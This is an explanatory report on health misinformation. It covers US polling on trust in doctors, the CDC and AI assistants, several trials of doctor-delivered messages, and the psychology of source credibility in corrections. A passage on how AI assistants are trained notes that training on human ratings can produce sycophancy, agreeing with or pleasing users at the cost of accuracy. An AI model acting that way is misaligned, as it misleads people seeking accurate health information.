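# Trusted Messengers and AI Assistants in Correcting Health Misinformation

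## Health myths, corrections and whom people trust

Health misinformation is any health claim that is false or misleading according to the best available evidence, whether or not the speaker means to mislead. A long-lived example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 American adults by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 66% said they had heard or read this claim (KFF, 2026).

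A parent who has heard the claim and whose one-year-old is due for the MMR vaccine can ask the child's doctor, ask a chatbot, or check the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues the federal vaccine recommendations. Even if all three gave the same answer, the parent might accept it from one and dismiss it from another. Official advice on this vaccine is also in dispute. An executive order from President Trump has called for splitting it into three separate shots over several visits, and KFF (2026) found in October that about half of parents mistakenly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children.

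A myth is a specific, widespread false claim about health, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. A correction, which researchers also call debunking, is a message that a claim is false, usually with an explanation of why. Public health campaigns often deliver corrections through a trusted messenger, a person or organization whose word the audience already takes seriously, such as a family doctor.

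Whether a claim is misinformation depends on the evidence, not the speaker's rank. In September 2025 the Trump administration warned of a possible link between autism and taking Tylenol (paracetamol) during pregnancy. A later review in *The Lancet* found no evidence that the drug raises the risk. KFF found that 77% of the public had heard the claim soon after the announcement, though only 4% called it definitely true.

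Trust is a listener's attitude toward a source, and it is warranted only if the source is trustworthy, meaning that it knows the facts and will report them honestly. A patient can trust a charming quack or distrust an agency whose advice is sound. Opinion polls measure only trust, so a high score for doctors is no evidence of how often they are right.

### How studies measure success

The simplest measure is a belief rating. KFF, for example, asks people to rate how true or false a claim is. In May 2026, 4% of adults said the myth that MMR vaccines cause autism was definitely true, 22% said probably true, 39% probably false and 33% definitely false. KFF calls the 61% who answered "probably" the "malleable middle", reasoning that people who are unsure are the most likely to change their minds. Trials of corrections often use a finer scale, such as 0 to 100.

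Studies can also measure intention, which is what people say they will do about a vaccine, or uptake, which is whether they get it. Clinic records are the best evidence of uptake, but many surveys rely on people's own reports.

In a hypothetical trial, half of 2,000 parents read a correction and the other half read something unrelated. All of them then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The parents who read the correction average 30 and the others average 40. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary around those averages, is 25. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the first group, 74% say they will vaccinate, compared with 70% in the second. The gain is four percentage points, or just under 6% in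 relative terms, and news stories often confuse the two. A year later, clinic records show that 68% of the children in each group got the vaccine. The effect could accurately be described as nearly medium, small or zero, depending on the measure.

In the May poll, 22% of parents said they had at some point skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, not counting COVID-19 and flu shots. According to CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large 'malleable middle' on vaccine misinformation*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, 57% of those parents believed or leaned towards the MMR–autism myth, as did 30% of the parents who had kept their children up to date. The up-to-date group is more than three times as large, so roughly two in three of the parents who believe or lean towards the myth have vaccinated on schedule. Correcting them cannot add shots that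 their children have already had, though it may be worth doing for other reasons (they talk to other parents, and may have more children). Of the parents who skipped or delayed, 43% did not lean towards this myth, so correcting it would not address whatever was holding them back.

The link between belief and behaviour remained when the analysts controlled for age, education and partisanship, but the direction of any causation is less clear. A parent may skip a vaccine because they believe a myth, or may miss an appointment and later believe the myth because it is a comfortable explanation.

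People who intend to follow health advice may still not do so because the clinic has no free slots, the cost is too high, a partner objects, or they forget. People also act on information they say they do not believe. A research letter in *JAMA*, which KFF (2026) summarised, used a 2024 national survey in which 78% of social media users said that health information there was false or misleading. More than a fifth had nonetheless made at least one health decision because of something they saw there.

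### Whom Americans trust

Doctors rank first in every recent US poll on whom people trust for health information. The table shows the share of adults who told KFF they had at least "a fair amount" of trust in each source to provide reliable health information, in results from July 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, oversees both agencies.

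| Source | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own doctor or provider | 86% | large majority | large majority |
| CDC | 51% | 58% | 49% |
| FDA | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| State government officials | 38% | 50% | 34% |
| Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | under half | 30% or less | 64% |
| President Trump | 24% | 30% or less | 61% |

People trust their own doctors more than they trust health agencies, and the gap has grown because trust in the agencies has fallen. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 87% of adults in August 2026 were confident that their own provider gives trustworthy information on public health, compared with 88% in September 2024. Over the same period, confidence in the CDC fell from 72% to 61%, and the share who were "very confident" in it fell from 29% to 13%.

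Other polls show a steeper fall. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 77% to 50% in a single year. Trust in state and local health agencies also fell but stayed higher, at 66% for state agencies and 70% for local ones. In September, Gallup found that only 26% of Americans rated the CDC's performance excellent or good, a record low (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, Axios). Gallup measured views of performance rather than trust, and a person can think an agency is doing a mediocre job and still trust what it publishes about measles.

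The CDC's ratings fell first among Republicans and then among Democrats. In 2019, before the pandemic, 70% of Republicans gave the agency a good rating in Gallup's poll, but by 2021 only 16% did. Democrats' ratings held steady through those years, then fell after Trump returned to office and Kennedy began replacing the CDC's leaders and narrowing its vaccine recommendations. The share of Democrats giving it a good rating dropped from 65% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. The Republican share had meanwhile recovered to 32%, so Republicans now rate the agency more highly than Democrats do.

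Whether Republicans now trust the CDC more than Democrats do depends on the question asked. In January, KFF (2026) found that 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC for vaccine information, though the Democratic figure had been 88% in September 2023. The Harvard poll put Republican trust at 67%, slightly higher than a year earlier. *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports a criticism of that poll by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg center and had no part in it. She told PBS that the pollsters asked about the CDC straight after two openly political questions about the eras before and during the Trump administration, which makes partisan answers more likely. The collapse in trust among Democrats is hard to doubt because it appears in all these polls, but the size of the Republican recovery is much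 less certain.

A campaign that relied on the CDC as its messenger would therefore have reached one half of the country in 2022 and closer to the other half in 2026, and neither very well. Doctors are the only source on KFF's list that large majorities of both parties trust. But 16% of adults told KFF in May that they have no doctor or other provider they trust to answer questions about their health, and KFF's *Poll* (2026) found that these people are more likely to lean towards believing vaccine myths.

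Falling trust in health agencies has not so far come with wider belief in the myths they reject. The share of adults who call the MMR–autism claim definitely or probably true was 24% in June 2023 and 26% in May 2026, a difference within the polls' margin of error. The share who call childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% to 57% in the latest year of the Harvard poll, but remains above its 2019 level.

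These figures are all American, and the swings follow American elections, so they are a poor guide to how people elsewhere regard their own health agencies.

### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a chatbot that uses a large language model to write its replies rather than choosing them from a script. KFF names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in its survey questions. In a KFF (2026) poll from late February and early March, 32% of adults had used an AI assistant for health information or advice in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), though search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. By May, according to KFF (2026), 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

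Most users (65%) said that wanting a quick answer was a major reason they used an assistant. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. This group may be using the assistant in place of a trusted doctor.

Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Weighted by the size of the two groups, that comes to about a third of all adults, slightly below the figure for state government officials. A single poll cannot establish whether good experiences build trust or people who already trust AI are more likely to try it.

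It is harder to tell how often people check the answers. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health saw a professional. These figures probably overstate checking, since some of those visits would have happened anyway and patients may never have mentioned the chatbot. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked online crowd workers about checking directly. Of the 63 who used chatbots for health information, only 12 had cross-checked it and 30 had followed the advice, both lower rates than for search engines or social media. The sample is tiny, and crowd workers are not typical patients, but chatbot users may have checked less partly because people have less need to verify advice they do not intend to follow.

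In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults thought they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, though the poll did not test whether they could. The share was 69% among those who use AI at least monthly.

Doctors mostly blame sources other than AI for what their patients get wrong. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise, but AI isn't behind* (2026) reports a survey by the Physicians Foundation in which 31% of doctors said that misinformation influences their patients a great deal, up from 24% a year earlier. Some 85% named social media as a big contributor, and 74% named word of mouth. About a third said that AI frequently contributes, but only 3% called chatbots the biggest driver. That 3% could be too low, because patients who pick up an error from a chatbot may not tell their doctor where it came from. Another 28% said that federal health agencies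 spread medical misinformation very often. A third of the doctors also lacked confidence that they had enough time in appointments to deal with misinformation, a limit that AI assistants don't share.

An AI assistant answers a parent's question about the MMR vaccine and autism by generating text piece by piece, rather than looking up an approved answer. Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To reply, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Many assistants also search the web and add the results to the text that the model continues. Because medical writing overwhelmingly rejects a link between MMR and autism, the assistant will probably reject it too, although the wording of the question and the earlier conversation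 shift the odds. A model with only this first training makes a poor adviser, because it continues text in any style, including that of an anti-vaccine forum. Developers therefore train it further on human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its replies score well with the second model. Much of an assistant's patient, helpful manner comes from this stage. But people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, so this training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes the answer less accurate.

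## Do people with a trusted doctor believe fewer myths because of the doctor?

The 16% of American adults who have no doctor they trust are more likely than other adults to believe vaccine myths. KFF's May 2026 poll asked people about four myths and whether they had a provider they trusted with questions about their own health. The table combines KFF's national figures with its breakdown by whether people had a trusted provider. *Consumers with trusted providers are less likely to believe vaccine myths*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, lists that breakdown in full. The mRNA vaccines in the third row include some COVID-19 shots.

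| Myth | Have heard it | Say definitely or probably true | With a trusted provider | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism | 66% | 26% | 24% | 39% |
| COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 46% | 27% | 24% | 46% |
| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | 36% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 29% | 17% | 16% | 27% |

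Only 3% to 8% of people answered "definitely true", depending on the myth, while 52% to 63% fell into the malleable middle. KFF also grouped people by their answers to all four questions. About 8% called every claim true, 55% called every claim false, and 31% gave mixed answers and said "probably" at least half the time. This mixed group included 44% of Republicans, 18% of Democrats and 45% of parents who had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine.

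The claim about COVID-19 deaths has the widest gap, and it is also the one whose support has grown. KFF found that 20% of adults leaned towards it in June 2023, 26% in January 2025 and 27% in May 2026. A loss of trusted doctors cannot explain the increase, because the share of adults who have one rose slightly over roughly the same period, from 81% to 84%.

CIDRAP quoted KFF analyst Alex Montero as saying that the link between lacking a trusted provider and believing myths "further underscores the role providers may play". The link held when KFF controlled for factors including age, race and ethnicity, education, partisanship and insurance coverage.

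Even if doctors caused the whole gap, giving every adult a trusted doctor would barely change the national figures. Most adults already have one, and so do nearly three-quarters of the people who lean towards the COVID-19 deaths claim. If the 16% of adults without a trusted doctor found one and their beliefs came to match everyone else's, the share of adults who lean towards the claim would drop from 27% to 24%.

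### Other explanations for the gap

People with a trusted doctor could believe fewer myths because the doctor corrects the ones they bring up. For example, a patient mentions a claim they saw on Facebook, the doctor explains why it is wrong, and the patient stops believing it. Someone without a trusted doctor doesn't have that conversation.

General distrust could produce the same gap without any such conversation. People who distrust experts in general are less likely to have a doctor they trust, and more likely to believe that experts are hiding vaccine deaths. KFF raises this possibility, and the wording of its question makes it more likely, because a person who sees the same doctor every year but thinks that doctor is paid off by drug companies should answer "no". Poor access to care is clearly part of the reason people lack a trusted provider, since 36% of those without one were uninsured,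 compared with 7% of the rest. But nearly two-thirds of those without a trusted provider had insurance.

Believing a myth may also make people trust their doctor less. A patient who became convinced in 2021 that COVID-19 vaccines were killing people had a reason to stop trusting a doctor who kept recommending them. This would help explain why the gap is 22 percentage points for the myth about COVID-19 deaths but between 11 and 15 for the other myths.

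These explanations could all be true at once, but they have different practical implications. If doctors correct myths, then more appointments should reduce belief in them. If distrust is the cause, people will distrust a new doctor too. And if believers are leaving their doctors, a correction from another source might help keep patients in care.

An invented example shows how large a difference in belief distrust alone could produce. Suppose 19% of people with a trusted provider are general distrusters, compared with 54% of people without one. Suppose also that 75% of distrusters and 12% of everyone else believe the COVID-19 deaths claim, whether or not they have a trusted provider. The table shows the result for every 100 people in each group.

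| | With a trusted provider | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusters | 19 | 54 |
| Distrusters who believe the claim (75%) | 14.3 | 40.5 |
| Everyone else | 81 | 46 |
| Others who believe the claim (12%) | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| All who believe the claim | 24 | 46 |

The last row matches KFF's result exactly, although the doctors in the example have no effect on anyone's beliefs.

Controlling for age, education or party would not remove this gap unless those factors closely predicted distrust. Among insured Republicans in their forties, say, those without a trusted doctor would still include more distrustful people. The most useful control would be a measure of distrust itself, which is not among the factors KFF lists. With that measure, an analyst could compare distrustful people with and without a trusted doctor, and in this example would find that 75% of both groups believe the claim.

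If 36% of the people without a provider were distrusters, rather than 54%, distrust would raise belief in that group to only 35%. Doctors, or something else, would then have to explain the remaining 11 of the 22 points. The poll's results are consistent with both cases.

Few adults have much reason to discuss the MMR vaccine or how mRNA works at an appointment, yet the gap on the myth about each is 15 points. This is weak evidence against the idea that conversations with doctors explain most of the gap. However, patients may generalise from their doctor's other advice or absorb the idea that vaccines are normal.

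### People who ask AI about their health

KFF's findings about AI and social media need the same caution. Among adults who use AI for health advice at least weekly (20% of all adults), 35% lean towards the MMR–autism myth, compared with 20% of those who never do. For social media, the figures are 37% and 16%. KFF reports that weekly AI users are also more likely to believe the myths about mRNA and the dangers of the measles vaccine, but it does not report a difference on COVID-19 deaths. The links held after KFF controlled for factors including age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. KFF does not name insurance among these controls, though it does for its finding about doctors.

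Chatbots might have taught people these myths or failed to correct them. Belief in the myths might also have led people to use chatbots, since a parent who half believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism has more reason to ask a chatbot about vaccines than a parent who has never thought about it. The poll did not record what people asked or what the chatbots answered.

Trouble getting care could also contribute to both. It was among the reasons people gave KFF for asking AI, and KFF (2026) later found that lower-income adults were more likely than others to cite cost and access as a reason for turning to social media or AI.

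Lacking a trusted doctor can explain only a little of the gap in myth belief between AI users and non-users, though. Belief in the MMR–autism myth differs by 15 points between people with and without a trusted doctor, and by the same amount between weekly AI users and people who never use AI for health. Doctors alone could explain all of the second gap only if every weekly user lacked a trusted doctor and every non-user had one. If 30% of weekly users and 10% of non-users lacked one, already a large difference, that would account for three points. Most of the rest would have to come from distrust, existing worries about vaccines, or the chatbots themselves.

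### Telling people what doctors think

A randomised trial deals with the problem of distrust by putting roughly equal numbers of distrustful people in each group. Researchers can't assign people to trust a doctor, but several have assigned them to hear from doctors or learn what doctors think. The kind of doctor matters. A patient's own doctor knows the patient and can answer questions. With an unknown doctor in a video, people see only a title and a face. A survey of the whole profession doesn't show them an individual doctor, but it can show that thousands of doctors agree.

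Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, tested a survey of this kind in the Czech Republic. In February 2021 they polled doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines, 2% did not, and the rest did not know. About 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. Only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, so those keen on the vaccines could have been over-represented. But 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, though no rule required it.

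When the researchers asked 2,101 adults what share of doctors trusted the vaccines, the average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%. Nearly nine in ten guessed too low. The researchers suspect this is partly because journalists tend to give both sides of a dispute similar amounts of time, which can make a small minority of sceptical doctors look like half the profession.

In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers. The other half saw nothing about the survey. They then questioned everyone repeatedly until the end of November, tracking each person's beliefs, intentions and uptake.

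Two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were about 5 percentage points higher than the control group's, a modest shift given that the average guess had been 28 points too low. The share who intended to get vaccinated was about 3 points higher. By July, when any adult could get the vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 points more likely to have had at least one dose, and the difference lasted through November. The estimates for those months ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 points, depending on the statistical controls. Since 70–75% of the control group had been vaccinated, the charts cut the number of unvaccinated people by roughly 13–16%.

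A single message rarely has an effect on behaviour that is as large as its effect on intentions and lasts for months. Bartoš and colleagues note that a fact such as "90% of doctors trust the approved vaccines" is easy to remember and may leave people with less reason to look for more information. The control group did not catch up, even during a severe wave of COVID-19 in November.

Vaccination was self-reported, and people who had seen the charts might have felt some pressure to say they had been vaccinated. To check, the researchers had a different survey company ask the same people whether they were vaccinated. Only two people, one from each group, told the first company they were vaccinated and the second that they were not. The researchers also asked for details from official vaccination certificates, and people who had seen the charts were no less able or willing to provide them. The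 effect was concentrated among people who had underestimated doctors' support and among those who had not planned to get vaccinated, as one would expect if the charts changed minds, though the researchers call these subgroup results tentative.

The trial changed people's beliefs about doctors' opinions. The researchers report no measure of belief in vaccine myths, so someone could have gone on thinking that mRNA changes DNA and had the shot anyway. Because the control group saw nothing, the trial also cannot show that agreement among doctors persuades people more than agreement among pharmacists or neighbours would. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which accurate information about other people's vaccination plans raised intentions by 1.9 points. That effect is smaller, but the two are only loosely comparable because they come from separate studies.

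The approach also depends on people being wrong about what doctors think. In a country where most people already know that doctors support a vaccine, the charts would correct few misperceptions.

### Unknown doctors on video

In May 2020, Alsan, Stanford and colleagues recruited 14,267 Black and Latinx adults through an online survey company for *Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages*. Most watched three videos in which doctors they did not know talked about COVID-19 symptoms, social distancing and masks, and then took a short test on which they could make up to seven errors. One in nine took the test before watching and served as the control group. In the control group, 73% made no errors, compared with 80% of those who watched the videos first. Because the test came straight after the videos, some of the improvement may be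 short-term recall. The videos did not significantly change how many links to further information people asked for.

*Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*, by Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues, improved on this design later that year. The study included 18,223 Black and White adults without a college degree. The control group also watched doctors, but these doctors talked about exercise, sugar and sleep. People who saw the COVID-19 videos averaged 2.1 errors out of a possible ten, compared with 2.4 in the control group. They asked for about 5% more links, and the average price they would pay for good masks rose from $14.07 to $14.58. The prices they named had real consequences, because the researchers held a draw in which some participants received either masks or a gift card, depending on their price.

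A few days later, the researchers reached about 6,000 of the participants for follow-up questions. The COVID-19 group's advantage in knowledge had shrunk from 11% fewer errors to 4% fewer. The group also reported slightly safer behaviour in wearing masks, washing their hands and keeping their distance, but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.08). The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists self-reported protective behaviour among the things the videos improved.

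Because doctors appeared in both sets of videos, the comparison measures the effect of what they said about COVID-19. It doesn't show whether an actor reading the same script would have done as well. The knowledge test also covered symptoms and precautions, and learning that loss of smell is a symptom is probably easier than giving up a belief that vaccines are deadly.

These trials used people who had agreed to take a survey and had time to watch. Breza, Stanford and colleagues instead bought Facebook ads in which doctors and nurses urged people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020 (*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, 2021). They randomly split 820 counties in 13 states into two groups and ran the ads in three-quarters of zip codes in one group and a quarter in the other. The 20-second videos reached about 12 million users before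 Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

The researchers measured behaviour using location data from Facebook users' phones. In the three days before each holiday, people in the counties with more ads cut their travel by about one percentage point more than people in the other counties. The ads made no difference to the share of people who left home on the holidays, which was about 72% in both groups. Over the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, zip codes with ads recorded 3.5% fewer COVID-19 infections than zip codes without them (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%).

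A 3.5% fall in infections is surprisingly large for such brief exposure. Users saw the ads about three times on average, and fewer than 2% of those views lasted at least 15 seconds. So at most one in twenty of the people reached could have seen most of a video, though many more saw a few seconds. The true effect may lie near the bottom of the range. A few cancelled trips may also have prevented whole chains of infection.

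Before the Christmas campaign, the researchers dropped 60 rural, strongly Republican counties because a few very hostile comments on the Thanksgiving ads had made them worry about a backlash. In the remaining counties, they found no significant difference between Republican and Democratic areas.

Breza and colleagues did not measure beliefs, so their trial is evidence only about behaviour. It compared more ads with fewer ads, and clinicians appeared in all of them. The results support using clinicians in a campaign rather than running no campaign, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they do not show that clinicians are better than celebrities or local figures.

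### The same script from a doctor and a patient

Researchers can tell whether a doctor adds anything to a message only by having someone else deliver the same words. *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos* reports a trial that did this with videos about prostate cancer. The researchers randomly assigned viewers to hear the same script from a Black doctor, a White doctor, a Black patient or a White patient. Both Black and White viewers trusted the information more when it came from a doctor. Among Black viewers, 72.5% had high trust in the information from a doctor, compared with 64.6% for a patient.

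This is good evidence that a doctor's title makes people trust a message more, even when the doctor is a stranger. It does not show whether viewers trusted the doctor's expertise or honesty, which other experiments have tried to separate. The experiment measured trust in the information, and people can trust a video about screening without booking a test. The topics, screening and clinical trials, were also much less contentious than vaccines and autism.

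### Matching the doctor's race to the patient's

Several of these trials also tested whether people respond more to a doctor of their own race. In the trial by Alsan and colleagues, Black participants who saw Black doctors asked for about 36% of the links offered, compared with 33% for those who saw doctors of another race or ethnicity. Latinx participants showed no such difference. According to *General and Tailored Covid-19 Health Messaging to Minorities in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, the videos improved knowledge whatever the doctor's race.

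Torres and colleagues found no effect of the doctor's race on knowledge, requests for links or reported behaviour. But their findings don't rule out the earlier result. Their estimate of the added effect of a Black doctor on Black participants' requests for links ranged from an 8% decrease to a 17% increase, which includes the earlier trial's increase of about 8%.

In the prostate cancer trial, 72.7% of Black viewers trusted the information when the speaker was Black, and 64.3% did when the speaker was White. White viewers' trust did not differ significantly by the speaker's race (Urology Times, 2023). In *Evaluation of online videos to engage viewers and support decision-making*, a study of videos about COVID-19 vaccination, viewers had 89% higher odds of watching to the end when they and the provider were of the same race. Watching to the end is a sign of attention, but it may not change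 what viewers believe.

The clearest effect of matching comes from a trial in which patients met the doctor in person. The researchers randomly assigned Black men to a Black or a non-Black male doctor and let them choose from several preventive services. According to J-PAL, the doctor's race made no difference when the men had seen only a photo of him. At that stage, about half chose simple checks such as blood pressure, and about 35% chose tests for diabetes and cholesterol, which need a finger prick. Advisory Board (2018), a healthcare research firm, reports that after talking with the doctor, men who saw a Black doctor chose more services than those who saw a non-Black doctor, especially services that involved a finger prick or an injection. The difference remained after controlling for the length of the visit.

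The photo had this effect only when a conversation followed, so something about the meeting must have mattered. The men may have asked more questions, or the doctors may have explained things differently. A video allows neither, which could be why matching has had smaller and less consistent effects on screen. J-PAL reports that money also raised demand in the trial, by 19 percentage points when the men were offered $5 for a flu shot before they had met any doctor.

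### A patient's own doctor

The doctors in these trials were either strangers to the participants or statistics in a chart, so the trials are better evidence for public campaigns than for the effect of a trusted family doctor. A health agency can reasonably expect that publicising doctors' support for a vaccine will raise uptake where people underestimate that support, and that clinicians' ads will change some behaviour compared with no ads. The idea that having a trusted doctor would lead people to give up their myths still depends on the correlation in KFF's poll.

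A patient's own doctor could well have more influence than a stranger on Facebook, because the doctor can find out what worries the patient and come back to it at the next visit. But most people with a trusted doctor have already had years of that doctor's advice, and a quarter of them still lean towards the claim about COVID-19 deaths. These people may be the hardest for doctors to persuade, or their doctors may never have raised the subject.

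Researchers could test this by having doctors phone a random half of their patients who are due for a vaccine. The researchers would ask both halves about specific myths before and after the calls, then check clinic records to see who got the vaccine. They would learn what doctors can do for patients they already have, but little about adults who have no doctor they trust.

Researchers could recruit a large number of people without a regular doctor, offer one to a random half, and ask everyone about trust and myths a year later. If doctors correct myths, belief in them should fall in the half that got the offer, mainly among people who had come to trust their new doctor's answers. If general distrust explains KFF's gap, people with new doctors would have more appointments, but their beliefs would change little.

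## Why a doctor's word carries weight, and how doctors use it

When a doctor tells parents that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, few of them have read the studies. Most have only the doctor's word to go on, and how much it should change their minds depends on how likely the doctor would be to say the same thing if the vaccine did cause autism.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, turns this into a calculation. Let p be the listener's belief that the myth is true before the source speaks. Let a be the chance that the source would deny the myth if it were true, and b the chance that the source would deny it if it were false. After a denial, the listener's belief should be:

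p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose a parent thinks a myth is 50% likely to be true, and that their doctor would deny it 95% of the time if it were false and 10% of the time if it were true. After the doctor denies it, the parent's belief should fall to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. Now suppose the denial comes from a health agency instead. The parent thinks the agency wants to protect the vaccine programme, and so would deny the myth 95% of the time if it were false and 90% of the time if it were true. The parent's belief should then fall only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49%.

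A parent who expects the CDC to deny a health claim whether or not it is true learns almost nothing from the denial, so it isn't stubborn of them to barely change their mind. Republicans in 2021 and Democrats in 2026 may both have heard the CDC this way.

An agency that denies only false claims could still leave this parent at 49%. Repeating the advertisement ten times would not help, because the parent expected that too. The agency would have to change the parent's view of what it would do if a vaccine really were harmful, perhaps by publicising cases in which it found a side effect and restricted a product. This parent would give more weight to an admission than to a denial. If the agency announced that the vaccine did cause autism, the parent's belief should rise from 50% to 67%, because they think such an announcement is twice as likely if the claim is true (10%) as if it is false (5%).

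Most people have also heard the myth from someone. If a friend's story has already raised the parent's belief in the myth to 75%, the doctor's denial should lower it to 24%, but the agency's would leave it at 74%. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) argues more generally that it is rational to keep using a corrected claim if the person correcting it is less credible than the person who first made it.

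People's beliefs seem to change roughly in line with this arithmetic, though nobody works it out at a clinic. In an experiment reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people became more confident in a claim after a reliable source made it and less confident after an unreliable source did, as if they thought the unreliable source was more likely to be wrong than right.

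### Expertise and trustworthiness

A source can fail a listener by not knowing the truth or by not telling it, so psychologists divide source credibility into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. A small extension of the model shows that the effect of each should depend on the other. Suppose a listener thinks a myth has a 50% chance of being true, and that a source judges whether it is true correctly 60% of the time in one case and 95% in another. The listener also thinks the source has some chance of reporting its conclusion honestly, and will otherwise deny the myth whatever it concluded. The table shows the listener's belief in the myth after a denial.

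| | Source is right 60% of the time | Source is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of honesty | 42% | 13% |
| 20% chance of honesty | 49% | 45% |

Greater expertise lowers belief by another 29 percentage points if the listener thinks the source is probably honest, but by only 4 points if they think it is probably dishonest. A distrusted agency would therefore gain little by advertising its scientists' qualifications.

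Experiments on the subject mostly use invented news stories. Participants read a report claiming, for example, that a mining company polluted a river. Later in the report, someone says the claim is wrong. Researchers then ask questions such as how to prevent similar incidents, and count how often the answers still rely on the false claim. People usually rely on it less after a correction but don't stop altogether. Psychologists call this remaining reliance the continued influence effect.

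In 2013, Guillory and Geraci tested corrections using a story about a politician accused of taking a bribe. They found that corrections worked better from trustworthy sources but no better from expert ones. Their "experts" included the politician and his campaign manager, who knew what had happened but had obvious reasons to lie.

Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, tried to separate expertise from trustworthiness more cleanly. They had a pilot group rate possible speakers for each story, then chose speakers who differed in one or both qualities. In their first experiment, 53 Australian students read six stories, and the researchers scored their reliance on the false claims from 0 to 10. The speaker's expertise made no detectable difference. The average score was 5.3 without a correction. After a correction from an untrustworthy speaker, it was 5.0 if the speaker lacked expertise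 and 5.2 if the speaker had it, neither reliably different from no correction. After a correction from a trustworthy speaker, it was 4.4 and 4.3 respectively.

The gain from trustworthiness was less than one point on a ten-point scale, and it did not appear in the second experiment, in which 68 students read corrections from either trustworthy or untrustworthy experts. Reliance on the false claim averaged 5.2 with trustworthy experts and 5.9 with untrustworthy ones, a difference that could have been due to chance, and neither correction did better than no correction (4.9). Ecker and Antonio suspect that the students became unusually sceptical because they had to rate the credibility of each message as they read it. The corrections were also denials without explanation, which earlier research had found to be weak. According to the paper's abstract, both experiments showed that trustworthiness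 matters, but only the first supports this.

In *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, Susmann and Wegener (2022) report that expertise helps when the expert has nothing to gain. They told 226 online workers that carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders had made a warehouse fire worse. A police investigator later said there was no evidence of such materials. Some participants read that he had investigated hundreds of fires, and others that this was his first. Half also read that he owned shares in the company and that they would lose value if the materials had been there.

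When the investigator had no shares, participants found the experienced man's correction about 0.8 points more believable on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers controlled for how honest he seemed. They also believed the false claim less, although the effect on the inferences they drew from it could have been due to chance. When he owned shares, his experience did not help and may have made him slightly less believable. In a second study, of 353 students, experience again mattered only when he had no stake. Some participants also read that he was known for his integrity, and others that he was rumoured to lie. Even when he had no shares, his reputation for honesty affected believability nearly twice as much as his experience did.

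This is close to the pattern in the table, and it fits medicine well. A patient who suspects that a paediatrician takes money from vaccine makers sees the doctor much as participants saw the investigator who owned shares, and a medical degree will not be enough to win that patient's trust.

People may also need a prompt to think about the source. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, ran an online experiment with 137 people in Poland, mostly students. In one story, a footballer was accused of doping, and participants read a denial from his manager (who had access to the facts but a motive to lie), a popular sports commentator (honest but without access) or the director of an anti-doping committee (honest and informed). Half the participants first received "inoculation" meant to build resistance to misinformation. They read a warning and then a short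 story about a supposedly harmful food additive that turned out to be safe. The researchers then told them how far the story had misled them and explained how misinformation works.

Without inoculation, all three kinds of correction somewhat reduced people's reliance on the false claims, with no reliable difference among them. After inoculation, corrections from honest and informed sources reduced that reliance to about the level seen when people had never read the claims. Corrections from honest but uninformed sources became slightly more effective, while those from informed sources with a stake in the matter became no more effective.

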